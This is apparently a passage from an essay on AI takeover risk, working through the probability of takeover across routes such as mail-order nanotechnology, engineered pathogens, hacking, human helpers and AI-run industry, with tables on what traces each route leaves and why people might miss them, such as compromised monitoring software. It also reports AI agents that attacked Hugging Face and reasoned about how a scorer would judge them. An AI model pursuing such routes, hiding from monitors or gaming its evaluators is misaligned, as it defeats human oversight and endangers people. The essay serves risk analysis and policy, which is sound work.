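Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that capable AI systems want a takeover and cooperate to achieve it. If they do, suppose that each of three routes has an independent 0.6 probability of working. At least one then works with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, so the total probability of takeover is

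0.2 × 0.936 ≈ 0.19.

The three routes aren't independent, because in 80 percent of cases the AI systems don't attempt any of them. The probability that at least one works therefore can't exceed 0.2, however many routes are added. Treating them as independent gives an answer that is much too high. Each route has an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the probability that at least one works would be 1 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.32.

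| Number of routes | Takeover probability if each works with probability 0.6 | Takeover probability if each works with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The argument therefore depends more on nanotechnology when the other routes are less likely to work. If each of three routes works with probability 0.6, removing one lowers the chance that at least one works by about a tenth. If each works with probability 0.1, removing one lowers that chance by nearly a third. Someone who thinks hacking, persuasion and business would almost certainly fail has good reason to care whether nanotechnology is possible, while someone who thinks they would probably succeed can ignore the question.

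The routes share the AI's motives, and nearly all of them also begin with a period in which the AI must stay hidden, so good monitoring could block several at once. If monitoring caught the AI half the time before any route was under way, every number in the table would halve.

In 2023 Shulman put the probability of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, up from perhaps 10 percent in the 2000s. Patel was surprised that Shulman wasn't more pessimistic after describing so many ways it could happen. Shulman's reasons for not being more pessimistic had little to do with the routes. He thought early systems might never develop hostile motives, because developers can test them in situations where even a little dishonesty would show. If hostile motives did appear, he thought people might still get enough useful work out of the systems to fix the problem before losing control.

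In 2022 Ricón thought ordinary training was extremely unlikely to produce a model that behaved differently when it recognised it was in training, because he saw no reason for it to develop a concept of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 reasoned about how a scorer would judge them, which weakens one of his reasons for thinking the shared premise about motives improbable.

Ricón also wants society to be harder to take over, through better biosecurity and cybersecurity, and suspects this may be easier than making AI safe. Ivan Vendrov, one of his reviewers on Nintil, compared this to dealing with dangerous self-driving cars by building taller barriers beside the road. Vendrov is mostly right on the arithmetic, because halving the 0.2 halves the risk, while closing one good route out of three barely reduces it. But Ricón answered that some people will misuse AI deliberately,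 and safer designs won't stop someone who doesn't use them.

### Which routes leave traces, and for how long

If Christiano is right about the order, people should see failed or partial takeover attempts by weaker systems before any AI can succeed, but they may see none if AI improves abruptly or if capable systems wait. The two routes would also leave different signs for people to notice.

| Route | What people could notice | Time to notice it | Why they might miss it |
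|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by mail order | DNA orders, deliveries and a helper | Days or weeks | Each order looks ordinary |
| Engineered pathogen | A laboratory, materials and skilled staff | Months or years | A government may protect the project |
| Hacking | Odd network traffic and altered records | Eight days at OpenAI, nine months in the 2020 Russian case | The monitoring software may be compromised |
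| Human helpers | Payments, messages and people who talk | Days for an errand, years for a conspiracy | Each helper sees only a small part |
| Business, robots and armies | Factories, electricity use and AI in official roles | Years | It looks like economic success |

The times for nanotechnology and pathogens are rough guesses. An AI that had to develop nanotechnology in a real laboratory would leave traces for years, much as a pathogen project would.

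The slowest route leaves the most visible traces, but they are also the least alarming. A robot factory is easy to see from outside, but it is much harder to see whether people could still switch it off, which is what matters. Compromised software would report that all was well, so people would need evidence that doesn't pass through it, such as readings from an electricity meter that no AI can alter.

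Even clear evidence may not persuade everyone. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI, meaning no event after which everyone would agree the danger was real. Christiano also thinks there may be no strong consensus until AI systems already pose a serious risk. According to Nintil, Grace objects that alarms need not be all-or-nothing. Concern about climate change grew as evidence accumulated, and concern about AI could grow the same way, given enough time.

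How much time governments have to respond depends partly on how fast AI-controlled industry grows. Suppose the world consists of ten equally strong blocs, and hostile AI systems control the industry of one while the other nine restrict AI and stop growing. That industry must grow ninefold to match the rest, which takes a little over three doublings. Governments would have more than three years to notice and change their policy if it doubled every year. If it doubled every week, they would have about three weeks, so any rules that could help would already need to be in place.

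Shulman sees the concentrated supply chain for AI chips as an opportunity to make such rules. The United States and its allies could require a government safety inspection before any company deployed a system trained on a much larger scale than earlier ones. The requirement would apply whichever route an AI might later take. But he warns that governments might set the standard too low for fear of a rival getting ahead.
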